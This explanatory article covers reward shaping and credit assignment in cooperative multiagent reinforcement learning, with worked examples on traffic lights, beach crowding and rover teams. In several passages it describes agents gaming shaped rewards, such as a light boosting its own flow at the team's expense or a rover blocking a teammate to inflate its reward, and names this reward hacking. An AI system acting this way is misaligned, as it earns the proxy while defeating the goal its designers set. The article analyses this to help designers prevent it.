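# Reward shaping for credit assignment in multiagent systems, and how agents exploit shaped rewards

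## Why teams of learning agents are given substitute rewards

In multiagent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, the agents share a single reward for the whole team's work. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals, cloud servers, power generators and groups of exploring robots. *COSAC* (2026) treats pipelines of language models as the same kind of problem, in which the models act in a fixed order and share one reward.

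The designer cares about the team's shared score, but agents have difficulty learning from it because it depends on everyone's actions, and no agent can easily tell what its own contributed. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, training each agent on a substitute reward that responds more directly to what that agent does. The risk is that the agents become very good at collecting the substitute reward while the team's actual work doesn't improve, or gets worse.

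### A street with three traffic lights

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a city where each traffic signal decides when to change, and success is the total traffic flow through all the junctions. A smaller version would have three lights, A, B and C, along one street.

The *state* is the full situation at a given moment, here the queue at every junction and the colour of every light. At each step a light takes an *action*, either holding its colour or switching. It observes only part of the state, the queue in front of it. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities of actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because a single observation is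 rarely enough (six waiting cars may be the start of a jam or the end of one). The three lights' policies together form the *joint policy*.

After each step the environment produces a reward, which is just a number. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over time. Where a task has no fixed end, that sum could grow without limit, so the designer multiplies each later reward by a further power of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

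return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a car that gets through ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one that gets through immediately. An agent learns by trying actions, seeing what returns follow, and shifting its policy toward the actions that led to higher returns.

The *system reward*, or G, is the whole team's score, which on this street is the total number of cars that pass the three junctions. A *local reward* depends only on the part of the system that one agent can observe, so B's would be the number of cars that pass B.

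The designer could train a single controller for three lights and not have to work out which light did what, but this becomes impractical as lights are added. Three lights with two actions each have eight possible joint actions, while a hundred have about 10³⁰, and Amato points out that the combined observations multiply in the same way. A central controller also needs fast and reliable communication with every junction. The most common methods therefore give each agent its own policy when the system runs, even if training uses central information.

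When agents adjust their policies separately, improvement can stop at a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A Nash equilibrium may not be the best joint policy. Suppose the street passes 60 cars a minute when all three lights run on a 90-second cycle, 50 when all three run on a 60-second cycle, and 30 when the cycles do not match. If every light receives G, both matched arrangements are equilibria. Lights that have settled on 60 seconds will stay there because switching any one of them to 90 lowers G.

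### Two kinds of credit assignment

Now suppose the score drops from 60 to 50. *Credit assignment* means working out what was responsible. Structural credit assignment is finding which agent caused the drop, and temporal credit assignment is finding which earlier action caused it. For example, B may have kept its light green forty seconds ago, and the extra cars have only now reached C.

Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, illustrate the structural problem with robot soccer, where a learning algorithm has to judge one player's part in a win. They illustrate the temporal problem with checkers, where a winning player cannot easily tell which moves helped and which hurt. They also prove that the temporal problem can be turned into the structural one by treating a single agent's decision in each state as if a separate team member had made it. A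 team that acts over many steps faces both problems at once. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this combination as one of the field's most persistent bottlenecks.

### How the rest of the team drowns out one agent

Suppose 100 agents each add either +1 or −1 to a team score, and each chooses at random at first. The designer wants a high score, so +1 is always the right choice. Each agent's contribution has a variance of 1, so the other 99 agents together contribute a variance of 99, or a standard deviation of about 10. An agent's own effect of 1 is therefore obscured by random variation of about 10 from the rest of the team.

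The team score is positive 50 percent of the time when the agent chooses +1 and 42 percent of the time when it chooses −1. To tell the two actions apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors between the average scores), the agent needs roughly 200 trials of each. It would need about 18 of each in a team of ten, and only one of each if it could see its own contribution.

The example is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the other 99 agents behave the same way throughout. Real teammates are learning too, so their behaviour changes while the agent is trying to average out its effects.

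Measurements on actual learning algorithms agree with the arithmetic. Many of these algorithms estimate a gradient, meaning the direction in which to adjust the policy, from sampled returns. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's estimate, in a team of N, as approximately

σ²(self) + (N − 1) σ²(others)

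The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from the other agents' exploration. In a one-step game used to test this, each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500.

Yang and Liu also measured how much performance suffered. In a simulated cloud service with two job dispatchers, two standard algorithms did about as well as Yang and Liu's own method. With ten dispatchers, the standard algorithms scored around −29, against −9.7 for theirs (closer to zero is better), despite training two and a half times as long. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because their method also has a queueing model built in. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) argues that, for algorithms of this family, the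 credit assignment problem and the fall in the signal-to-noise ratio as the team grows are the same problem.

Could a cleverer algorithm get round the problem while still using only the shared score? Bagnell and Ng proved that in the worst case it cannot. Their argument is a counting one. Give each of n agents two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and decide at random which is which. The global reward is the average of n zeros and ones, so it can take only n + 1 different values. After m trials a learner has seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible records, and a deterministic learner can therefore end up with at most that many different policies. There are 2ⁿ possible right answers. Unless m is large enough, that limited stock of policies will probably contain nothing close to the right one. To come within 0.05 of the best possible score, the learner needs at least

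m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials, which is close to proportional to n. For a city with 100,000 lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng speak of something on the order of 100,000 days. That figure drops the constant and the logarithm. With both left in, the bound comes to about 2,800 days, or between seven and eight years, and this is a minimum.

The same paper shows that learners need far fewer trials in large systems if they can see local rewards. If each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, and the system reward is the average of the local ones, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 100 agents to 100,000 then multiplies that factor by 2.5 instead of by roughly a thousand. The result assumes that the designer knows which agents affect each other and already has a policy that explores every local situation often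 enough. Bagnell and Ng call the second assumption fairly strong.

### When the score is nearly always zero

In the example with 100 agents, every action changed the score a little, but many tasks provide less feedback. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams that act for a long time and then receive one outcome, such as a battle won or lost. If 100 agents each take 200 actions before the result arrives, there is only one number for judging 20,000 actions.

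Worse, the team's reward may never change. Averaging over more trials eventually overcomes noise, but it doesn't help if every reward is zero. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) gives the example of a team that must make sure an area holds no intruders. The area contains scattered polygons, and the team succeeds only if agents observe all the faces of a polygon at the same moment, which takes three agents for a triangle and four for a square. If each agent has a one in ten chance of being in the right place, three agents will succeed by accident once in a thousand attempts on average, and four once in ten thousand. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, including those in which two of the three agents did the right thing.

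### Shaped rewards and the trouble with them

A *shaped reward* is a substitute or additional reward that the designer gives during training to make learning easier. Some papers call it a surrogate reward. In the intruder task, the designer might reward an agent for reaching a polygon before its partners arrive. On the street, the shaped reward might be each light's local reward.

Dixit and colleagues describe substitute rewards as "stepping stones" that lead agents toward the system reward. They warn that the designer has to make sure the two align, or "agents will learn to exploit them and disregard the actual system performance." They offer this as background to their own method, not as something they tested.

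On the street, 20 cars a minute normally pass each junction, so G is 60. Suppose B learns to hold the main street green for longer. Then 25 cars a minute pass B, but they pile up at C, where the flow falls to 10. B's local reward rises by 5, but the system reward falls by 5. A learning algorithm that receives only B's local reward will reinforce this behaviour, because the entire loss occurs at C, which B does not observe. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent's action can change the future states and rewards of other agents, so an agent that optimises only its own share can drift away from the team's objective.

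*Exploitation* of a shaped reward is behaviour that earns the shaped reward without raising the system reward, or while lowering it. It is a form of reward hacking. The agent need not be cunning to do this, because the algorithm adjusts its policy toward whatever raises the reward it receives, as B's long green does.

Designers can replace the system reward with a shaped reward, so that the agent trains on the substitute alone, or they can keep the system reward and add a bonus. Local rewards and difference rewards are both substitutes. A difference reward is the system reward minus what it would have been without the agent. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus instead. Its team reward arrives only when every agent has finished its assigned task, so each agent also receives a reward for finishing its own. In the experiments, this addition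 was crucial for learning the best policies.

When a substitute replaces the system reward, anything it leaves out has no influence on training. Adding a bonus keeps the system reward in the sum, which gives some protection, but a large enough bonus can outweigh it, and a bonus does not always help. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, tried both approaches on a simulated beach where 100 agents spread themselves over five sections. The team aims to avoid sections that are too crowded or too empty, and to mix two types of agent evenly. They scored each approach by the range and quality of the trade-offs it found between these two aims, with 3.35 as the best possible result.

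| What each agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward in place of G | 3.32 |
| G plus one bonus | 2.85 |
| G alone | 2.16 |
| G plus a different bonus | 1.97 |
| Local reward in place of G | 1.94 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1.61 |

One bonus helped the team considerably, but the other left it worse off than having no bonus. Despite its speed advantages, the local reward did worse than the noisy system reward. These results don't prove that agents exploited the rewards, because a low final score can have other causes.

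The most common of those causes is slow learning, which calls for a different remedy. Suppose the three lights have trained for a week and the traffic is still bad. If their shaped rewards are also low and rise slowly along with G, the agents are probably learning slowly, and more trials or a less noisy reward should help. If the shaped rewards have climbed steadily while G stayed flat or fell, the lights have learned behaviour the designer didn't want, and another week of training will entrench it.

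Bagnell and Ng found this trade-off in a simulated computer network where agents decide which machines to reboot. Machines fail at random, and each failure makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail. Agents trained on local rewards learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward, but they were not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative solution.

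## Choosing what each agent is paid for

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer turned the two sides of this trade-off, fast learning and good cooperation, into properties that a designer can check for any proposed reward. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they studied large groups of learning agents with one overall score and asked what reward each agent should receive so that the score rises when every agent pursues its own reward.

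### Two tests for a reward

The first test is *alignment*, which Wolpert and Tumer call factoredness. Write z for everything the team does, and split it into zᵢ, the part agent i controls, and z₋ᵢ, the part the other agents control. Agent i's reward gᵢ is aligned with the system reward if, for any two cases z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

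An agent that raises an aligned reward by changing its own action cannot lower G. G itself trivially passes this test. On the street with three lights, B's local reward fails it, because B's long green raises that reward from 20 to 25 while lowering G from 60 to 55.

The definition applies to one agent's change at a time and places no condition on the other agents' rewards. An agent with an aligned reward may still lower a teammate's reward, as long as it does not lower G.

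The second test is *sensitivity*, or learnability in the older papers. It is a ratio of signal to noise:

sensitivity of gᵢ = (average change in gᵢ when only agent i's action changes) / (average change in gᵢ when only the others' actions change)

When 100 agents each add +1 or −1 to a team score G at random, redrawing one agent's choice moves G by 1 on average, because half the time the choice stays the same and half the time G moves by 2. Redrawing the other 99 choices moves G by about 11 on average. The sensitivity of G is the ratio of the two, about 0.09. If the agent received only its own +1 or −1, the other agents' choices would not affect its reward, so the denominator would be zero and the sensitivity infinite.

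Wolpert and Tumer also define a gradient version for very small changes. They warn that a single value means nothing, because it changes with the units. The measure is useful for comparing two rewards for the same agent in the same situation.

In general, no reward can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly sensitive. Suppose an agent chooses a number x, the rest of the team produces a number y, and G is x times y. A perfectly sensitive reward would depend on x alone. But raising x helps the team when y is positive and hurts it when y is negative, so a reward that ignores y will sometimes encourage the agent to change x in the wrong direction. Wolpert and Tumer recommend putting more weight on alignment as the team gets closer to an equilibrium, so that it does not settle at the wrong one.

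### The difference reward

The *difference reward*, D, which subtracts what the team would have scored without the agent, does well on both tests in many problems:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ represents either the agent's absence or a default action that replaces its own. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

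To see why D is aligned in a one-step game, let agent i switch from action a to action a′ while everyone else carries on as before. Then

Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = [G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] − [G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] = G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term contains only the others' actions and the default, so it does not depend on what agent i chose. It is the same in both brackets and cancels. D therefore changes by the same amount as G, which is more than alignment requires.

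The argument works for any default, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also notes. The default does affect how sensitive the reward is. Wolpert and Tumer set it to zero for simplicity, but say that a designer should pick the value that makes the reward most sensitive.

They also prove that every aligned reward must be an increasing function of G. The shape of that function may depend on what the other agents do but not on agent i's own action. Subtracting from G a term that agent i cannot influence is one of the simplest ways to satisfy this.

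The sensitivity comes from the same subtraction, because much of what the other agents do affects both terms equally and cancels. In the game with 100 agents, G without agent i is the sum of the other 99 choices, so D is the agent's own +1 or −1.

D gets a team to an equilibrium faster than G does, but it doesn't help the team leave a poor one. D and G rank an agent's options identically, so a one-step game has the same Nash equilibria under either reward, including the bad ones. For example, if the three lights have settled on a 60-second cycle, a light that switches to 90 seconds lowers both G and its own difference reward by 20, with G falling from 50 to 30.

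An earlier proof covered only two-player games with a single aim. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any number of agents and to teams with several aims at once. The extended proof assumes that states and actions are discrete and that a joint action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The theorem covers only the immediate rewards available in a given state, which matters once a task has more than one step.

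### A hundred agents on a beach

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the three rewards on an earlier version of Mannion and colleagues' beach, in which crowding is the only concern. Each of the 100 agents starts at a hotel on one of the five sections and either stays there or moves to a neighbouring one. A section with x agents on it produces a reward of

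L(x) = x · exp(−x/7)

and G is the sum over the five sections. The formula peaks at 7 agents, the section's capacity, and falls off on either side.

The five sections have comfortable room for 35 of the 100 agents, so some sections must be crowded. The best arrangement puts 7 agents on each of four sections and the remaining 72 on the fifth. Each section of 7 produces 2.575 and the section of 72 produces 0.002, so G is about 10.30. If the agents spread out evenly, each section of 20 produces 1.149 and G is 5.74.

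The best policy is to give up one section to the surplus agents, because each new arrival does less harm once a section is full enough. The 8th agent on a section lowers that section's reward by 0.024. The loss per arrival peaks at about 0.135 around the 14th agent, then falls to 0.103 by the 21st and 0.0003 by the 72nd.

Suppose one agent in the best arrangement moves from the crowd to a section of 7. If its local reward is the reward of the section it is on, that reward rises from 0.002 to 2.551. But the section it joins now has 8 agents and produces slightly less than before, while the output of the section it left barely changes, so G falls from 10.303 to 10.280. The agent's difference reward is its section's reward minus what the section would produce with one agent fewer. The move lowers it from L(72) − L(71) = −0.0003 to L(8) − L(7) = −0.0239.

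The result is reversed for the even split, where an agent gains by moving alone under D but not under local rewards. An agent that moves from one section of 20 to another raises the second to 21, and its local reward drops from 1.149 to 1.046. The even split is therefore a Nash equilibrium under local rewards, although its system reward is 44 percent below the best.

| One agent's change | Its local reward | Its difference reward | G |
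|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the crowd of 72 for a section of 7 | +2.549 | −0.024 | −0.024 |
| Leaves one section of 20 for another | −0.103 | +0.007 | +0.007 |

The gain of 0.007 is small, but each move leaves one section more crowded and another less so, which makes the next move more attractive.

Devlin and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Over 30 runs, agents trained on local rewards did worst, those trained on G did significantly better, and those trained on D did significantly better still. Mannion and colleagues' two-aim version has 19 best possible trade-offs, meaning results where doing better on one aim requires doing worse on the other. Agents trained on D found 16 of them, while those trained on G or on local rewards found none.

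*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) reports an older experiment that recorded where the agents went. Each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to visit a bar, with the same reward formula and a capacity of 6. In a typical run, agents trained on D had sorted themselves by week 2,000 into 6 on each of six nights and 132 on the seventh, with an average system reward of 13.05. The average with agents trained on G was 6.01. Those agents eventually reached the best arrangement, but took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with D. Wolpert and colleagues put the sensitivity of D at roughly 11 times that of G.

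The third reward they tried split each night's takings equally among the agents who came that night. Each agent could choose only its own night, and the emptiest night always offered the biggest share, so the agents spread evenly over the week and earned 3.25. The agents' shares add up to G, so G would rise if everyone's share rose, but no single agent can make that happen. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point with rush-hour drivers. If the aim is for everyone to arrive quickly and each driver simply hurries, the traffic as a whole is slow.

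A second version of the bar problem was even harsher because only one night of the week counted. Every agent that received an equal share of the reward had a reason to come that night, and when they did, there was almost no reward to share.

### Where local rewards hold their own

Devlin and colleagues' second test gave a different result. Four agents start near the centre of a grid and have to observe four points of interest near the corners. One point, chosen at random before each run, is worth 5 and the others are worth 1. An agent within two squares of a point observes it at full value. Farther away, the value is divided by the square of the distance, and beyond ten squares it is zero. Only the best observation of each point counts toward G. An agent's local reward is the total value of its own observations, even when a teammate has a better view.

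This local reward is not aligned either. Each agent does best by going to the point worth 5, but if they all go there, G is about 5 per step, compared with 8 for a team that spreads out. Even so, agents trained on local rewards matched those trained on D on a 10 × 10 grid and significantly outperformed them on a 100 × 100 grid, where 5 percent of actions fail.

Devlin and colleagues attribute the small-grid result to the local reward's high signal-to-noise ratio. In this game, the local reward depends only on the agent's own position, so it is perfectly sensitive. They add that agents here are less likely to work at cross-purposes than in the beach game. An extra agent at a point of interest wastes its time but does no other harm, whereas an extra agent on a full section of beach lowers the reward of everyone there. Misalignment therefore does less damage here than in the beach game.

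Devlin and colleagues say less about why the local reward did better on the large grid, but one possible reason follows from the formulas. Suppose one agent is already standing next to the point worth 5, and a second agent moves from six squares away to five. The second agent's local reward rises from 0.14 to 0.20, so it learns that it is going the right way. Its difference reward is zero at both distances because its teammate has the better view. If the teammate were elsewhere, the same step would earn a positive difference reward. Agents on the large grid can tell only which block of squares they are in and cannot see their teammates, so this variation looks like noise to them. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference reward works best when the underlying reward has a slope throughout.

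A good local reward may therefore work better than a more complex one if agents can do little damage to each other by chasing it. Devlin and colleagues' remedy was to add potential-based shaping to D. This combination, which they call DRiP, outperformed every other reward on both grids.

### When earlier actions change what the others do

The derivation of D assumed that the other agents would carry on as before. In a task with many steps they may not, because agent i's current action can change where its teammates are later.

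Suppose two rovers score by photographing a rock, and only the best photograph counts. Rover B has the better camera, so its photograph would be worth 12 and rover A's would be worth 10. A is standing in a narrow pass that B must get through to see the rock. A can see the rock from either side of the pass. In the first step, A either moves aside or stays put. In the second, each rover that can see the rock photographs it.

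If A moves aside, B gets through and G is 12. Removing A at that moment would leave G at 12, so A's difference reward is 12 − 12 = 0. If A stays put, B never reaches the rock and G is 10. Removing A at that moment would leave no photograph, so A's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10. A therefore gets a higher reward for blocking B, even though blocking lowers G by 2.

This example is consistent with the theorem of Mannion and colleagues, because in each separate state D still ranks A's immediate options as G does. But A's first action determines the next state, and the subtracted term is larger in one of the possible next states than in the other. A can therefore raise its total by making the team helpless without it. The example also qualifies the statement by Devlin and colleagues that any action which raises D raises G. They point out that D must change the Nash equilibria in some problems,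 and they offer CaP, a second combination with potential-based shaping, for designers who need a guarantee that the equilibria stay the same.

Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's *effect set* as everything that a change in its action would alter, in any agent and at any later time. In the hypothetical case, the designer sets the whole effect set to a fixed value instead of removing only the agent. A's effect set includes B's position in the second step. With both rovers removed, the subtracted term is zero whatever A does, so A's reward ranks its options in the same order as G.

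A designer who has a simulator could instead rerun the whole episode without A. B would get through and score 12, so the subtracted term would be 12 in both cases.

| What A receives | A moves aside | A stays in the pass |
|---|---|---|
| G | 12 | 10 |
| D, removing A from the second step only | 0 | 10 |
| D, fixing everything A affects | 12 | 10 |
| D, rerunning the episode without A | 0 | −2 |

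Fixing the effect set needs no simulator, because the hypothetical case doesn't have to be physically possible. The designer needs only the actual history, the formula for G, and a good idea of what the agent affects. A larger effect set makes the reward less sensitive, because less of the others' behaviour remains in the subtracted term to cancel the noise. For A, the reward has turned back into G. In the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues could treat each agent's effect set as little more than its own future choices, since one visitor in 168 hardly influences the rest. That approximation was accurate enough for the agents to reach the best arrangement.

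Calculating D takes information about the whole team, but a designer may be tempted to use only the part that the agent can observe. Agogino and Tumer show that when the missing part is the future, a reward truncated this way is very sensitive but reduces to the immediate reward for the current step, counting everything afterwards as zero. No one would knowingly design a many-step learner to ignore the future, but the same kind of omission is hard to spot in a large team. An estimate of D that fills in the unseen part does better than the truncated reward.

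Two recent papers directly measure an agent's influence on its teammates. One of them, *MAGIC* (2026), trains a model to predict how the situation will develop, then runs it twice, once with the agent's real action and once with that action replaced. The difference between the teammates' predicted futures becomes a score for how strongly the action affected them. The designer still has to establish whether the effect was good for the team, because the score measures only its strength.

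*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) keeps the agents' local rewards separate instead of using a hypothetical team. It uses a graph of which agents can influence which others at each step to find the earliest time one agent's action can affect another. Each agent then learns from its own local reward plus each teammate's local reward from the time its action can affect that teammate. If B's extra cars need forty seconds to reach C, C's flow counts toward B's action only after that.

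Le and Ta prove that leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the average direction of learning, since the action could not have affected them. For N agents that never affect one another, their upper bound on the number of trials needed is smaller than the standard one by a factor of N. If every agent can reach every other in a single step, little can be left out, and the method is close to learning from G. The method also needs the right graph, which the designer must know or learn from data.

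### Mixing an agent's own reward with the team's

A cruder option is to give each agent a weighted average of its own reward and the team's. The best-known case is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system of five agents that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the weight "team spirit". With a weight of τ, each agent receives

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the average reward of the team

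The weight τ ranges from 0, where each agent receives only its own reward, to 1, where all five receive the same reward. A low weight reduces the noise that teammates add to each agent's reward, which helps early on, when agents are still learning basic skills. OpenAI gradually raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0. In a second, simplified training run, it raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8, starting on the thirteenth day. That run reached the original system's skill level before the planned increase to 1.0.

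This is weak evidence for any particular schedule, because OpenAI changed the weight along with other settings during one very long run and could not do separate experiments. The paper does not claim that its settings were the best.

In the three-light example, B's long green raises B's own flow by 5 but lowers the total by 5, so the average over the three lights falls by 1.67. B gains from the long green as long as 5(1 − τ) is larger than 1.67τ, which is true for any team spirit weight τ below 0.75. A weight of 0.8 would therefore remove B's incentive to choose the long green, but 0.3 would not.

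The threshold also rises with the size of the team, because an average over more agents dilutes the same loss. With 30 lights and the same gain and loss, τ would have to exceed 0.97. The agent would then be learning from a reward very close to G and almost as noisy. Raising τ improves alignment but reduces sensitivity, and a designer who doesn't know the worst thing an agent could do to its teammates can't tell which weight is safe.

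Designers still use the method because it is easy to apply. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) trains three language-model agents, each to reproduce the judgements of one group of human annotators. An agent scores 1 for matching its own group's majority, and all three score 1 if their majority vote matches the annotators' majority. When the two rewards have equal weight, training keeps any answer that earned either one. An agent can therefore learn from an answer that was wrong for its own group if its two teammates' votes matched the annotators' majority.

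### What the difference reward costs

G requires one evaluation of the team's performance, and D requires an additional evaluation of a hypothetical team for each agent. *Look Back* (2026) compares methods in a one-step game with K agents, counting each real or hypothetical evaluation as one interaction with the environment. D takes 1 + K interactions per episode, while COMA, which compares each agent's action with a range of alternatives, takes 1 + 20K. For 60 agents, that is 61 interactions for D and 1,201 for COMA. The paper's own method takes 1 + 3K. With ten million interactions, it beat D in teams of 8 and 20 and did about as well in a team of 60.

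With some formulas for G, an agent needs very little information to compute D. On the beach, an agent affects only the section it is on, so the terms for the other four sections cancel and the agent only needs to know how many others are on its section. Agents in the bar likewise need only the attendance for their own night, while computing G requires the attendance for all seven.

On a real street, nobody can observe what the traffic would have been at 8.15 this morning if light B had followed its default cycle, so the designer has to simulate or estimate it. Removing an agent can also create a situation that the rest of the team has never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a team in which regional agents supply findings to a global agent that writes the final report. To calculate D, the researchers deleted one regional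 agent's findings and had the global agent write the report without them. The resulting score partly measured how well the global agent handled unfamiliar, incomplete input. The paper concludes that a simple shared reward was enough for this team.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reflects the same view of G and trains every agent in a team of language models on the collective result, with no individual credit. It cites earlier work on StarCraft, a combat video game, in which agents trained separately on the team reward did as well as agents trained with counterfactual methods. The bar problem suggests that this result is less likely to hold for large teams. When only one night counted, agents trained on G did well in small groups but got steadily worse as the group grew, while group size made little difference to agents trained on D.

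## Stepping-stone rewards for tasks that need several agents at once

A difference reward removes much of the noise that teammates add to G, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot change G by itself. This is usually the case in a *tightly coupled* task, which gives no reward unless several agents act together. Suppose three rovers have to observe a target at the same moment, and only one is there. G is zero with or without that rover, so its difference reward is zero, the same as it would get for observing nothing.

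In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019) trained 30 simulated rovers on a map with eight targets, each of which needed six rovers. Over 50 trials, teams trained on G and teams trained on D each averaged a score of 0.

### The rover problem

Most of the research on this difficulty comes from Tumer's group at Oregon State University and uses the same simulated task. Rovers drive around a flat map looking for targets, which the papers call points of interest. A target's *coupling* is the number of rovers that must be within its observation radius at the same time. In a typical version with a coupling of m,

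G = sum over observed targets of (target's value / average distance of the m nearest rovers)

A target with fewer than m rovers in range adds nothing. Each rover has coarse sensors that divide its surroundings into four quadrants and give two numbers for each: how many targets and how many other rovers are nearby. A small neural network turns these eight numbers into a movement. The sensors do not show how many partners a target needs.

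The examples below ignore distance, so a target worth 9 with a coupling of 3 adds 9 to G when at least three rovers are in range and adds nothing otherwise.

### Adding partners who are not there

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, turned the difference reward around. Instead of removing the agent from the team, the calculation adds n hypothetical partners, which are copies of the agent standing where it stands:

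D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n partners added) − G(z)] / n

A lone rover at the target worth 9 has D = 0. Adding one hypothetical partner gives two observers, which is still too few, so D++(1) = (0 − 0)/1 = 0. Adding two partners gives three observers, which is enough, so D++(2) = (9 − 0)/2 = 4.5. This 4.5 is a *stepping-stone reward*, a reward for an action that would help the team if other agents took the complementary actions.

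Dividing by n, the number of hypothetical partners, makes the reward rise as real rovers replace hypothetical ones. A lone rover needs two hypothetical partners and earns 4.5. When a second real rover arrives, each needs only one hypothetical partner, and the reward, D++(1), is 9.

| Real rovers at the target | G | D | D++(1) | D++(2) | Reward each rover receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
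| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D++ cannot be used alone, because it drops to zero as soon as the third real rover arrives. The target is already observed, so more partners would add nothing, and each rover's reward would fall from 9 to 0 at the moment the team succeeds. Rahmattalabi and colleagues therefore calculate D as well and use the higher of the two. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, set the procedure out in full:

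1. Calculate the agent's difference reward D.
2. Calculate D++ with one partner fewer than the coupling, which is two partners for a coupling of 3.
3. If this D++ is no higher than D, give the agent D and stop.
4. Otherwise, start again from one partner and add them one at a time. Give the agent the first D++ that is higher than the one before it.
5. If none is higher, give the agent D.

The formula has no value for zero partners, so the first comparison in step 4 needs a starting value, and zero is the natural choice. For the lone rover, D is 0 and D++(2) is 4.5, so the procedure goes on to step 4. D++(1) is 0, which is no improvement, but D++(2) is higher, so the rover receives 4.5. With two real rovers, the search stops at the first partner and each receives 9. With three, step 3 applies and each receives D. With four, everyone's D is zero because the team could spare any one of them,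 so all four have a reason to look elsewhere even though only one is surplus.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested the method with 12 robots and 10 targets, at couplings of 3 and 6. They evolved a separate population of neural networks for each robot, formed teams by drawing one network from each population, and kept the networks that scored best. D++ outperformed both G and D. In *Counterfactuals in a Multiagent Domain*, a student project by the same group, Tumer, Bejarano and colleagues spread the hypothetical partners over all the targets within an agent's range. With 20 agents and a coupling of 5, this did somewhat better than putting them all at one target.

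The method takes a lot of computation because every agent needs several evaluations of G at every learning step. It also requires the formula for G, which must score teams that never existed.

### Teams with different kinds of rover

Adding copies of an agent does not help when a target needs different kinds of rover. If a target requires one rover with a camera, one with a drill and one with a thermometer, copies of the camera rover cannot complete the team, so D++ stays at zero however many the designer adds.

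Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer let each agent learn which partners to imagine. The agent keeps a count of the types that have produced a stepping-stone reward and combines it with a prior belief about each type. Its estimate of how often type k will be useful is

(count for type k + prior weight of k) / (total count + sum of the prior weights)

Suppose each of the three types starts with a prior weight of 1, and twelve imagined partners have earned rewards, nine of them drills and three thermometers. The estimates are then 10/15 for drills, 4/15 for thermometers and 1/15 for cameras. In the full method, the agent samples from the range of plausible estimates instead of always picking the top one, so it still tries the other types occasionally.

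With three rover types, agents trained on G or standard D++ failed to learn. Choosing partner types at random worked fairly well, and learned choices did over 40 percent better than random ones. This advantage lasted as the number of types rose to 15, while random choice quickly got worse and standard D++ scored almost nothing beyond nine types.

An agent can also fail to learn which partner it needs. When Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer gave an agent a strong but mistaken prior, it ended up rating all three types at about one in three. Their method also assumes that agents know which other types are on the team.

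Rahmattalabi and colleagues reported that D++ did well with mixed teams. They tested nine robots on 15 targets. Each target needed one robot of each of three types, or three of one type and one of each of the others. Copies of a single robot couldn't have met either requirement, so the hypothetical partners in D++ were probably not all copies of the agent.

### The Exploratory Gaussian Reward

If the formula for G is unknown, a neural network could learn to predict G from experience, but in a tightly coupled task nearly every observed value of G is zero. Dixit and colleagues introduced the *Exploratory Gaussian Reward* (EGR) in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*. EGR uses a model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

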